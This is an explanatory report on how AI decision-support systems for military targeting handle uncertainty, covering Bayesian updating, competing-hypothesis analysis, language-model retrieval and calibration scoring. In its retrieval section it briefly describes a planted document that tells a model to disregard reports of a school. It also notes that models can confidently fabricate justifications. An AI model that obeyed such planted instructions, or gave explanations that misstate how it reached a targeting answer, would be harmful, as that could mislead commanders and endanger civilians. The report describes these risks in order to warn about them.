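# Reasoning under uncertainty in AI decision-support systems for military judgements

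## What is an AI decision-support system, and what is uncertain in a military judgement?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information and give people assessments, options or recommendations, while a person still formally makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems for tasks ranging from predicting engine failures to choosing bombing targets. Targeting is the most debated use, because an error can kill civilians and often nobody can check the system's answer before someone has to act on it.

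Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it ran largely on decision trees. Traditional programs of this kind follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large sets of examples. An officer can work through the range formula by hand, but no one can do that with an image model that labels a shape as a rocket launcher. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in some uses it appears to weaken it.

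### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. It differs from decision support in who or what picks the particular target at the time of the attack. Software that analyses drone video and recommends a strike is decision support as long as a person decides. The same image model becomes part of an autonomous weapon if it runs on a drone's guidance computer with authority to choose the target. Outlook India describes a case close to the line between the two, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation, operators had steered the drone towards the station, while onboard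 software selected the specific object to hit.

Governments have struggled to define "autonomous weapon". In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what the term meant. By September, 128 states had agreed to define one as one or more weapons that together can locate, select and strike a target without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The agreement doesn't restrict anything yet. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

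How much a decision-support system leaves to the human also varies. A commander who has an hour and the original video decides much more than one who has ten seconds and a button. US doctrine may be moving towards leaving humans less to decide. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, reports that the doctrine contrasts current practice, where "a human initiates actions", with future systems where AI initiates them and humans monitor.

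### Language models, databases and sensors

A large language model is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text, so that it answers questions and reasons in written language. It works by predicting, fragment by fragment, how a text is likely to continue. Its training ended before this morning's drone flight, so other software has to bring the news in. MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir that Wood and colleagues describe, has a typical arrangement. Image models pick out vehicles, structures and changes in terrain. Language-processing software pulls people, places and signs of intent out of reports and intercepted messages. A user can then query the results in plain English, or set a rule that triggers an alert. (Wood and colleagues rely partly on Palantir's own claims here, and they remark that journalists often echo the company's marketing without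 scrutiny.)

In the simplest design, the software answers a question by searching the stored records and passing the matching ones as text to the language model, which writes a reply. The language model receives the words "truck, 02:10, north gate", but not the blurred image they came from. If the image model mistook a bus for a truck, the briefing will repeat the mistake. The language model can also add errors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

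An "agent" is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search, and can keep working without a new question each time. Agents are now usually built around a language model.

### A targeting decision, step by step

In an invented example, a walled building stands at the edge of a town near the front. It has antennas on its roof, and drone video shows vehicles coming and going at night. One informant reports that enemy officers direct the local fighting from inside. A hypothesis is one of several rival explanations of the same evidence. One hypothesis here is that the building is a command post. Another is that it is a school, with antennas for its internet link and vehicles bringing food at night to families sheltering in the classrooms.

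Nadibaidze and colleagues describe targeting as a cycle in which armed forces designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and they think software could be used at every stage. Forces divide the cycle in different ways, but seven steps are enough to follow the walled building through it.

1. *Find.* Something has to draw attention to the building in the first place. Image models scan drone and satellite pictures for antennas, vehicles and changes since the last pass, and other software flags unusual patterns of movement.
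2. *Identify.* Analysts ask what the building is. Software pools the imagery with communications data and written reports and proposes a label. It may also predict who the visitors are; Nadibaidze and colleagues mention systems that infer a person's links to an armed group, or rank within it, from that person's contacts.
3. *Verify.* Somebody should now test the label against evidence that did not produce it. The revised US doctrine foresees AI comparing data from several platforms to corroborate what each has collected. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public maps could flag anomalies for human review, and a map entry reading "primary school" would be one.
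4. *Assess expected harm.* Planners estimate who is in and around the building and what a given weapon would do to them. Software calculates blast and fragmentation. That part rests on physics. The number of people asleep inside rests on whatever the sensors and sources happened to catch.
5. *Approve.* Software ranks the options and drafts the briefing; a commander accepts one, refuses or asks for more. Under the doctrine commanders answer for "priorities, effects, and timing" whatever automated tool they use.
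6. *Strike.* Programs match an available weapon to the target and pass on the coordinates. They can also keep watching the site, which matters if a bus pulls up at the gate.
7. *Review.* Image models compare pictures from before and after. A collapsed roof confirms that the weapon hit the building. It tells nobody whether the building was a command post.

Only the fifth step is formally the decision, but by then software may have chosen which building the commander looks at, what label it has and which options appear on the screen. Because the seventh step is weak, the people who build and use these systems often never learn whether the second step went right.

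### Systems in use and on the market

Maven Smart System is the largest US example. Palantir develops it, and it combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that, according to a Pentagon official, more than 100,000 personnel use it. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. On 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including reserves. Before then, only specific commands had access, and only over a secret-level network, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. US forces used Maven, with Anthropic's language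 model Claude running through it, in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

NATO bought a version in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out a German purchase in April because he found it unthinkable to give a private company's staff access to a national military database. Palantir responds that customers keep full operational control and can run the system without its employees.

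On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced Agent Network, a set of tools for commanders. AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office took its new name in November, with its programmes unchanged. Palantir and Lumbra, a newer, veteran-led company, supply technology. The first uses are in military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled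 Battle Management*.

The department promises testing and oversight, and states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By the definition above, that makes it decision support. But its stated purpose is to shorten the time between noticing a development and acting on it, and the verification step adds to that time.

Reliability is a separate worry. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software firm SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited number of operations per fragment of text and so cannot reliably do tasks that need more computation. His argument applies most strongly to a model working alone, since an agent can hand a calculation to ordinary software. A defence official outside the programme told Defense One that units are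 starting to build their own agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

Other projects are extending the same tools to smaller units and other commands. The US Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million in October 2026 for applications in its new command software (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with their headquarters, according to an account of a US government audit (Report, 2026, *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы*). At Transportation Command, which moves US troops and cargo, embedded engineers built about 33 applications in two weeks, including one that summarises the past day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps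 in Iran war, official says*). These figures come from an official of the command that built the tools, and they measure speed, not whether a summary leaves out an important flight.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) list systems from outside the US, including the French company Thales's Anticipe, which combines a wargame with machine learning, and a "combat intelligence guidance" system from the Chinese firm StarSee. They sort the tasks that decision-support systems are meant to help with into awareness (where everyone is), planning (what we could do) and prediction (what will happen), and they trust the last group least. According to the research they cite, few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated.

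### Five kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the software labels the walled building a command post with a probability of 80 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent may have quite different causes, and the cause determines whether a commander should wait for another drone pass.

Some uncertainty comes from missing data, as when nobody has seen inside a building. Collecting more data helps most with this kind of uncertainty, but the gap may be in the examples from which the model learned. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to spot flooded buildings around Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs, and CSET adds that data about combat are scarce to begin with. More data also can't remove all uncertainty about the future. After enough tosses of a fair coin, you can be nearly certain that heads comes up half the time, but you still know nothing more about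 the next toss. Probasco and colleagues use this example to explain why no sensor can remove all uncertainty about where the enemy will move.

Data also go out of date. The informant visited the building three weeks ago, and the officers may have left since. Fresh observation helps with this, but it is easily confused with fast delivery. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) describes a Pentagon solicitation for software that displays data within five seconds of arrival, which would not make the informant's three-week-old report any more current.

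Deliberate deception adds further uncertainty. The enemy may have put dummy antennas on an empty building to draw fire, or the informant may have a grudge against the owner. Whether more data help depends on where they come from. Ten more photographs of the dummy antennas make the false label seem more certain. A source that the deceiver does not control, such as a record of whether the antennas ever transmit, can reveal the deception, at least until the enemy starts transmitting from them.

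Ambiguous meaning is harder to notice because no information is missing, old or false. Vehicles really do come at night, but this fits a command post changing shifts about as well as a school receiving food. A hundred more nights of the same video would not help decide between the two explanations. An observation reduces this uncertainty if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than the other, such as children filing in each morning or armed guards checking every driver. Evidence is useful here to the extent that it separates the explanations, so a system can gather a great deal of it and still leave the uncertainty largely unresolved.

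The last kind is disagreement about values. Two officers may agree that the building is a command post and that a family of six lives against its back wall, and still disagree about whether destroying it is worth the danger to the family. Better data can show that the family has four members instead of six, or can end the dispute by showing that the family has moved away. If the family is there, more sensor data will not settle how much its safety should weigh against the military gain.

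## How does a machine weigh competing hypotheses?

Most of the evidence from the drones and the informant about the walled building could fit either a command post or a school. To judge which is more likely, a system has to combine many pieces of weak evidence. Some systems calculate with explicit probabilities. Others count how many pieces of evidence contradict each hypothesis, learn weights from questions with known answers, or leave the weighing to a language model.

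### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The left side is the odds after the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, or the odds before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is.

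The numbers in this example are invented. Planners give the walled building a 5 per cent prior probability of being a command post and treat "school" as the only alternative. The informant then reports that enemy officers direct the fighting from inside. The planners judge this report eight times as probable if the building is a command post as if it is a school, so they multiply the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 8. This gives 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30 per cent. An allied intelligence service then reports the same thing, and the planners give its report a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds become 48 to 19, or about 72 per cent.

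The 72 per cent is right only if the two reports are independent. Suppose the allied service got its information from the same informant. It would have passed on his claim whether or not the claim was true, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 30 per cent. Bayes' rule can handle this, because the likelihood ratio for each new item should take account of everything already counted. But services often hide their sources even from allies, and if nobody knows that the reports share a source, a program that simply multiplies will treat them as independent and reach 72 per cent.

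The prior is often a guess. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that it may be a measured base rate, an even chance or a subjective judgement. Nobody has counted how many walled buildings near this front are command posts. The same two independent reports give a probability of 98 per cent if the planners start from an even chance, but 33 per cent if they start from 1 per cent. A commander who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it came from the reports.

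The possibility of deception changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose an honest informant would report a command post 40 per cent of the time if there was one and 5 per cent of the time if there wasn't, which gives the ratio of 8. If there is a 10 per cent chance that he holds a grudge and would make the accusation regardless, the ratio drops to about 3, and his report alone raises the probability to 14 per cent instead of 30. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, recall the informant code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on an Iraqi biological weapons programme. His claims were fabricated, but they provided significant evidence for the 2003 invasion.

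The calculation also cannot account for an explanation that nobody entered. Suppose the planners also give a prior of 5 per cent to the building being an empty decoy, leaving 90 per cent for the school. If it is a decoy, the enemy has fooled both the informant and an independent allied source, so their reports are as probable for a decoy as for a command post. The result is 42 per cent for each of those and 16 per cent for the school. Without the decoy on the list, the program would have divided the full 100 per cent between the command post and the school.

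### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised a method that doesn't require putting numbers on the evidence. His description of it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, starts with the observation that analysts often pick the answer they suspect is right and look for information that supports it, without noticing that most of it would also support other answers.

Heuer has them list every reasonable hypothesis first, preferably in a group with different backgrounds. They write the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. Assumptions go in as evidence, and so does the absence of anything they should be seeing. They then take one row at a time and mark whether the item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. For the walled building, with some further invented observations, the matrix might look like this:

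| Evidence | Command post | School | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antennas on the roof | C | C | C |
| Vehicles come and go at night | C | C | C |
| Armed guards check every driver | C | I | C |
| No military radio traffic from the roof | I | C | C |
| Number of inconsistencies | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The antennas and the night traffic are consistent with every hypothesis. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. In Bayesian terms, an item that is equally probable under every hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. Analysts delete such items from the matrix. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, because they could find plenty of supporting evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis. Before reporting, they check whether the conclusion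 would still hold if a crucial item of evidence were wrong. In the report, they discuss how likely each hypothesis is and list future observations that would indicate a mistake.

The decoy hypothesis ranks first in this matrix, which should make an analyst suspicious. People who build decoys try to make them match whatever the other side can observe, so a deception hypothesis will have few contradictions. The matrix also doesn't record how rare decoys may be, and the letter C doesn't show how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than another. Antennas are possible on both a school and a command post, but if they are eight times more common on command posts, the deleted row should have counted as much as the informant's report.

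Heuer anticipated part of this. He said the count gave only a rough ranking and suggested that analysts could write probabilities in the cells. He also wanted them to keep deception on the list of hypotheses until they had searched for it systematically, because a well-run deception leaves little evidence.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, object to the scoring rule used in the analysis of competing hypotheses. In the common version, analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, and add up only the negative numbers. A hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 then loses to one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although four items strongly support the loser. They suspect the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but an intelligence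 hypothesis usually concerns a single case, and one inconsistent observation seldom refutes it. For example, guards at a building's gate make it less likely to be a school, but they don't rule that out in a town at war.

### Does the method help analysts?

A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and analysis of competing hypotheses is one of the best known. There was little evidence for it at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 comparison by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, in which the structured method did better than less formal approaches. Later experiments have mostly failed to find a benefit.

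The most direct test involved 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with about 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in the method and then had to use it, while the rest could work as they liked. All the analysts had to say which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it, and they could assume that the man had told the truth. Bayes' rule, with the characteristics treated as independent, gives a probability of 46 per cent for the Conda tribe, 31 per cent for Dengo, 15 per cent for Bango and 8 per cent for Acanda.

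Dhami and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the trained analysts and 33 per cent of the untrained analysts correctly chose Conda. A blind guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. Only 12 per cent of the trained group used the population shares, against 52 per cent of the untrained group. Without those shares, the same calculation puts Acanda, which has just 5 per cent of the population, slightly ahead of Conda.

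The trained analysts also strayed from the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, and only one applied the rating scale consistently from item to item. The experiment therefore tested the method as people use it after brief training, which may differ from how well it could work if followed exactly. Software would apply the scale consistently, but it would still use the questionable scoring rule every time.

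Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. Each analyst's four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent in the trained group and 154 per cent in the other. The typical error was 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points. The training did help analysts tell useful evidence from useless evidence. The trained group's ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with the true values, against 0.17 for the other group, but this didn't make their final probabilities more accurate.

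Adjusting each person's figures to add up to 100 per cent, then averaging them over all 50 people, worked better and cut the error by 61 per cent. The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But averaging more people also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which did not happen with random numbers.

Supporters of the method can reply that the task was artificial. It supplied the full list of hypotheses, so the step of thinking up alternatives had little chance to help. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which fails on tidy data is unlikely to do better on messy data, but this doesn't address the objection about the list. Karvetski and Mandel tested messier evidence by giving 227 Canadian graduates police cases with vague wording and informants of varying reliability. Half the participants used a software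 version of the method, which made their probabilities no more coherent. The participants weren't analysts, though, and they were again given the list of hypotheses.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses also doesn't prevent double counting. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which users rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared the method with one that took people through Bayes' rule factor by factor. Neither improved accuracy or dealt well with correlated evidence, so the repeated report of the walled building could mislead users of either. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the method has little or no overall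 benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful.

The matrix is still a convenient way for a system designer to show which evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses, and a language model can now fill one in. But the number of inconsistencies in the matrix is a poor basis for a probability.

### Learned weights: IBM's Watson

IBM built Watson to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it beat two former champions. Watson's software, DeepQA, generated many possible answers and scored them all before choosing one. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010) illustrates this with a clue about cell division that asks for the "liquid cushioning the nucleus".

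The software first worked out what the clue was asking for, in this case a liquid. Searches then produced candidate answers, including plasma, cytoplasm, vacuole and blood. The system retrieved further evidence for each candidate, and more than 100 different analytic programs scored it. One program, which checked only whether the candidate was a liquid, gave plasma 0.7 and cytoplasm, the right answer, 0.2. A retrieved passage described cytoplasm as a fluid surrounding the nucleus, and the system had learned from other text that a fluid is a liquid. Finally, a statistical model combined each candidate's scores into one confidence figure.

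That model took its weights from training data, giving more weight to scorers that had tended to favour correct answers. Nobody had to invent a prior or a likelihood ratio, and a model trained on all the scores together can detect that two scorers usually repeat each other. This only works with a large supply of solved examples, which exists for quiz questions but often not for targeting decisions. Weights learned from quizzes or medical records may not suit informants, and they don't allow for an opponent who plants evidence. The scoring stage also can't recover an answer that the searches missed.

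Soldiers saw a use for Watson almost at once. In Armed Forces Journal's *The robot general* (2011), Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Cruz imagined it as a commander's executive officer, tracking battlefield data and making recommendations in conversation. He also wanted it to search intelligence for suspicious patterns, and claimed that this would have helped before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He acknowledged that Watson filled a room with servers, struggled with puns and had won only 71 per cent of its practice matches.

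Marlin (2018), a US Army major, proposed in the monograph *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases* that software should find patterns and analysts should decide what they mean. She argued that machines have no "socialization process" and can therefore reach assessments that would not occur to people. She is right in the sense that software has no career interests, but a learned system depends on examples that people selected and labelled, so it can reproduce their blind spots.

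### Systems that build arguments

Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues at George Mason University developed TIACRITIS, a system that builds a tree of claims an analyst can inspect. In *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, they demonstrate it on an invented case in which a canister of radioactive caesium has gone missing from a warehouse. The argument that terrorists will set off a dirty bomb in Washington has several steps: the canister is missing, somebody stole it, the thief belonged to a terrorist group, the group will build a bomb, and it will use the bomb in Washington. Each step has alternatives; for example, the canister might have been misplaced or used in a company project.

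The analyst and the software break each claim into simpler ones until evidence can directly support or refute them. For example, the claim that a canister is missing from a warehouse divides into the claims that it was once there, that it is no longer there and that nobody checked it out. The analyst judges the relevance and believability of each item of evidence, using verbal grades such as "likely" (55 to 75 per cent) or "almost certain". For a witness, the software prompts the analyst to assess competence and credibility, including whether the person was in a position to see what happened.

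The program then combines the grades by simple rules. It grades each item of evidence by the weaker of its relevance and its believability. If several items support a claim, the claim gets the grade of the strongest. If a claim requires several things to be true, the analyst can have the program use the grade of the weakest.

These rules avoid the mistake with the informant because only the strongest item counts, so a repeated report can't raise the grade. But an independent second report can't raise it either, so corroboration has no effect. The weakest-link rule also overstates confidence in long arguments. If each of five steps has an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the rule still rates the conclusion "likely", although all five hold only 17 per cent of the time.

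A later system from the same group, MASH, automates more of the work. *Instructing a Cognitive Agent to Perform Sensemaking in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, by Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, describes how MASH responds to an alert about heat at a uranium plant. It proposes that the plant is enriching uranium, that there has been an explosion or that somebody has attacked the plant, then sends software agents to look for evidence that would distinguish between these hypotheses. An expert teaches MASH by working through one case, and it generalises the steps into rules for similar cases. The group tested it in a simulated environment, without real sensors.

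MASH keeps the number of hypotheses manageable by discarding those that lack supporting evidence before the next step. Heuer warned against this because a hypothesis without evidence is unproven rather than disproved, and he gave deception as an example. MASH could discard the true explanation early for lack of evidence, and it could never propose one that its rules and vocabulary don't cover.

AIDA (Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to build software that would draw several conflicting interpretations of an event from text, speech, images and video and keep them side by side. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart in US intelligence, launched REASON in 2023. According to Bokhari's student policy memo, *LLMs to Fill the Void*, REASON points analysts to relevant information they have missed, including information against their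 conclusion, compares rival explanations and shows gaps in the reasoning. REASON reviews a person's draft, whereas Bokhari would like AI to do much of the drafting and people to check it. The result would then depend on how well they check.

### Language models with retrieval

A language model turns the question and the retrieved documents into long lists of numbers and passes them through layers of calculation to predict each fragment of its reply. It has no separate entry for a prior and no list of likelihood ratios, so any weighing of the informant against the drone video happens somewhere inside those calculations. Engineers can record every number involved and still not know how much the informant affected the reply.

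The search determines which passages the model receives. Retrieval software commonly represents the query and each stored passage as lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A query such as "evidence that the building is a command post" tends to return reports that mention command posts, while a municipal record of a primary school at the same address may rank too low to reach the model. The user has then unintentionally favoured one hypothesis, which is the habit Heuer wanted to break.

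A designer can have an agent search further for evidence of a school, a clinic or a decoy before it answers. This is an advantage over a fixed list of hypotheses, because a language model can suggest explanations that no programmer entered. The agent can also pass numbers to ordinary software that applies Bayes' rule correctly. But if the model made up a likelihood ratio of 8, the result will be unreliable even if the arithmetic is correct.

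Agents create new ways to count the same evidence twice. One agent summarises the informant's report as "probable command post" and saves the note. Another retrieves the note, the original report and the allied version of it, and now has three documents that all come from one man. The text doesn't show their shared origin unless the notes list their sources. An enemy can exploit the same weakness by planting one story on many websites. A planted document can also contain an instruction, such as to disregard reports of a school. The model may follow it because it receives instructions and evidence together in the same text.

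Written explanations offer less protection than they appear to. If a model gives its answer before its reasons, the reasons can't have produced the answer. Many current models write out steps first, and those steps can affect the answer because they become part of the text the model uses to generate it. Everything else in that text can also affect the answer, including the order of the reports or a leading question, and the steps may not mention any of it. Training rewards explanations that people find convincing or that accompany correct answers, but this doesn't ensure that the explanations describe how the model reached its answer.

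An evaluator can test a model's explanation by changing the evidence. If the explanation for the answer "command post" is that armed guards were present, the evaluator can delete the guards from the reports and run the question again. If the answer stays the same, the guards were not decisive. If the answer changes when the evaluator only reorders the documents, the explanation left out something that affected the answer.

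### Where the confidence figure comes from

When a system that uses a language model displays "command post: 80 per cent", the figure may be the probability the model gave to "yes" as the next fragment of text after a question such as "Is this a command post?" That probability depends on how the question is worded, and in a longer answer it is split among phrases that mean the same thing, such as "command post" and "headquarters". The software may instead have asked the model how confident it was. In that case, "80 per cent" is generated text like the rest of the reply, and does not necessarily come from a separate calculation.

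A third method is to run the question 20 times and report how many answers agreed, say 16, which shows how stable the answer is. But all 20 runs used the same model and probably the same documents, so if the informant lied, all 20 answers may repeat his lie.

Designers can also train a separate model to convert such signals into a probability, much as DeepQA did in its last stage. This can improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true, but it again requires many past cases with known outcomes. The percentage on some displays may measure something other than the probability of the hypothesis. An image model's 80 per cent may refer to the label "antenna", and a search engine's to how closely a document matches the query. A commander who reads either figure as the chance that the building is a command post could be badly wrong, even if the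 software has worked as designed.

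## How is reasoning evaluated when the right answer is unclear?

A system's estimate that a building is 80 per cent likely to be a command post deserves trust if about eight in ten buildings with that estimate turn out to be command posts. Evaluators can check this only if someone later learns what the buildings were. Otherwise, they can test the system on scenarios with a known answer, replay past events or grade its reasoning, but these methods give less direct evidence of how often the system will be wrong about new buildings.

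### When the truth comes out

To measure calibration, evaluators group a system's past answers by the probability it gave and compare that probability with the share that proved correct. If a system gave each of ten buildings a 90 per cent probability of being a command post, and ground troops later found that six of them were, the system was overconfident.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, summarises a record of probability estimates in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so a lower score is better. If a system gives ten claims a probability of 90 per cent each and six are true, the squared gap is 0.01 for each true claim and 0.81 for each false one, and the score is 0.33. Giving 60 per cent every time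 would have scored 0.24, and even 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25.

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, a system does best by stating the true probability. If the real chance is 60 per cent, a forecast of 60 per cent has the lowest expected score. If the score used the gap without squaring it, the best forecast would be 100 per cent.

If a claim is true of six buildings out of ten, a system that gives it a probability of 60 per cent for every building is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a commander choose among them. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. Evaluators can measure it by pairing every true claim with every false one and counting how often the true claim got the higher probability.

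| Answers about the ten buildings | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | Overconfident | None | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | Exact | None | 0.24 |
| 30% for the six command posts, 20% for the other four | Poor | Perfect | 0.31 |
| 90% for the six command posts, 10% for the other four | Slightly too cautious | Perfect | 0.01 |

A commander who saw only figures of 30 per cent and 20 per cent would probably leave all the buildings alone, even though the figures separate the two kinds of building perfectly. Engineers can often fix this by converting the figures to a better scale, but not if the system gives every building the same figure.

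Brier scores from different sets of cases are hard to compare because they depend partly on the mix of cases. Of the 0.33 score, 0.24 comes from the mix of six command posts and four other buildings, and only 0.09 from overconfidence. If nine of the ten buildings had been command posts, the same answers would have scored 0.09 in total.

Small samples can also mislead. If a calibrated system is 90 per cent confident about each of ten buildings, it will be right about six or fewer of them only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so six correct answers are good evidence of overconfidence. But it will be right about eight or fewer 26 per cent of the time, so getting eight right would be very weak evidence. Both figures assume that the cases are independent. If all ten labels came from one informant, the four errors in the first example may all come from a single mistake.

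The buildings that people check may also be unrepresentative. Troops have little reason to search a building that the system classified as a school, so if it was actually a command post, the error may never be recorded.

### Rare and costly errors

An average score can obscure a few errors that matter more than all the rest. Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on 1,000 buildings. The first assigns a 95 per cent probability to the right label for 990 of them, but 5 per cent for the other ten, which are schools that it labels command posts. The second assigns 89 per cent to the right label for all 1,000. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0115 against 0.0121, although a commander who followed it would bomb ten schools.

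Overall accuracy has the same weakness. If those ten are the only schools among the 1,000 buildings, a program that never labels a building a school is 99 per cent accurate, but its recall for schools, the share of real schools it finds, is zero. Evaluators therefore need separate results for schools, hospitals and other places where an error could kill many civilians. They can also weight each kind of error by its severity, but somebody then has to decide how many missed command posts are as bad as one bombed school, which is a value judgement.

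Another safeguard is to let a system decline to answer when it is too uncertain. DAIS, a British and American defence research alliance, worked on a technique called evidential deep learning, in which an image classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each label. In the usual formula for two labels, the probability of a label is its evidence plus 1, divided by the total evidence plus 2. The uncertainty is 2 divided by the same denominator. With evidence of 8 for "command post" and 0 for "school", the probability of "command post" is 90 per cent and the uncertainty is 0.20. With evidence of 80 and 8, the probability is still 90 per cent, but the uncertainty is only 0.02.

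According to DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a network that produces figures for the evidence behind its answers can detect inputs unlike its training data, and accuracy rises when the system leaves its most uncertain cases to people. The researchers had tested this technique only on simulated and academic data. Because the network produces the evidence figures itself, it could give a convincing decoy a high figure. Evaluators also have to report how many cases a system declined, because it can look accurate by answering only the easy ones.

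### Scenarios with a built-in answer

In an invented scenario the designer sets the truth and every probability, so Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer. IARPA used this approach in its ICArUS programme, in which research teams built computer models of how the human brain makes sense of incomplete evidence. *Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)* (Burns, 2014) sets out the challenge problem for the programme's second phase, a game called TACTICS.

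The player, Blue, has to work out what an opponent, Red, will do and how to respond. Red's intent leads to a tactic, the tactic to an action, and the action to features that show up in data. Blue sees the data and reasons back towards the intent. In one of the settings that Burns analyses, signals intelligence picks up a signal 60 per cent of the time when Red is going to attack and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, so a signal has a likelihood ratio of 3. If Blue put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent beforehand, Blue should raise it to 56 per cent after a signal and lower it to 18 per cent if there is none. An evaluator can compare a player's answers with these figures without waiting to see whether Red attacks.

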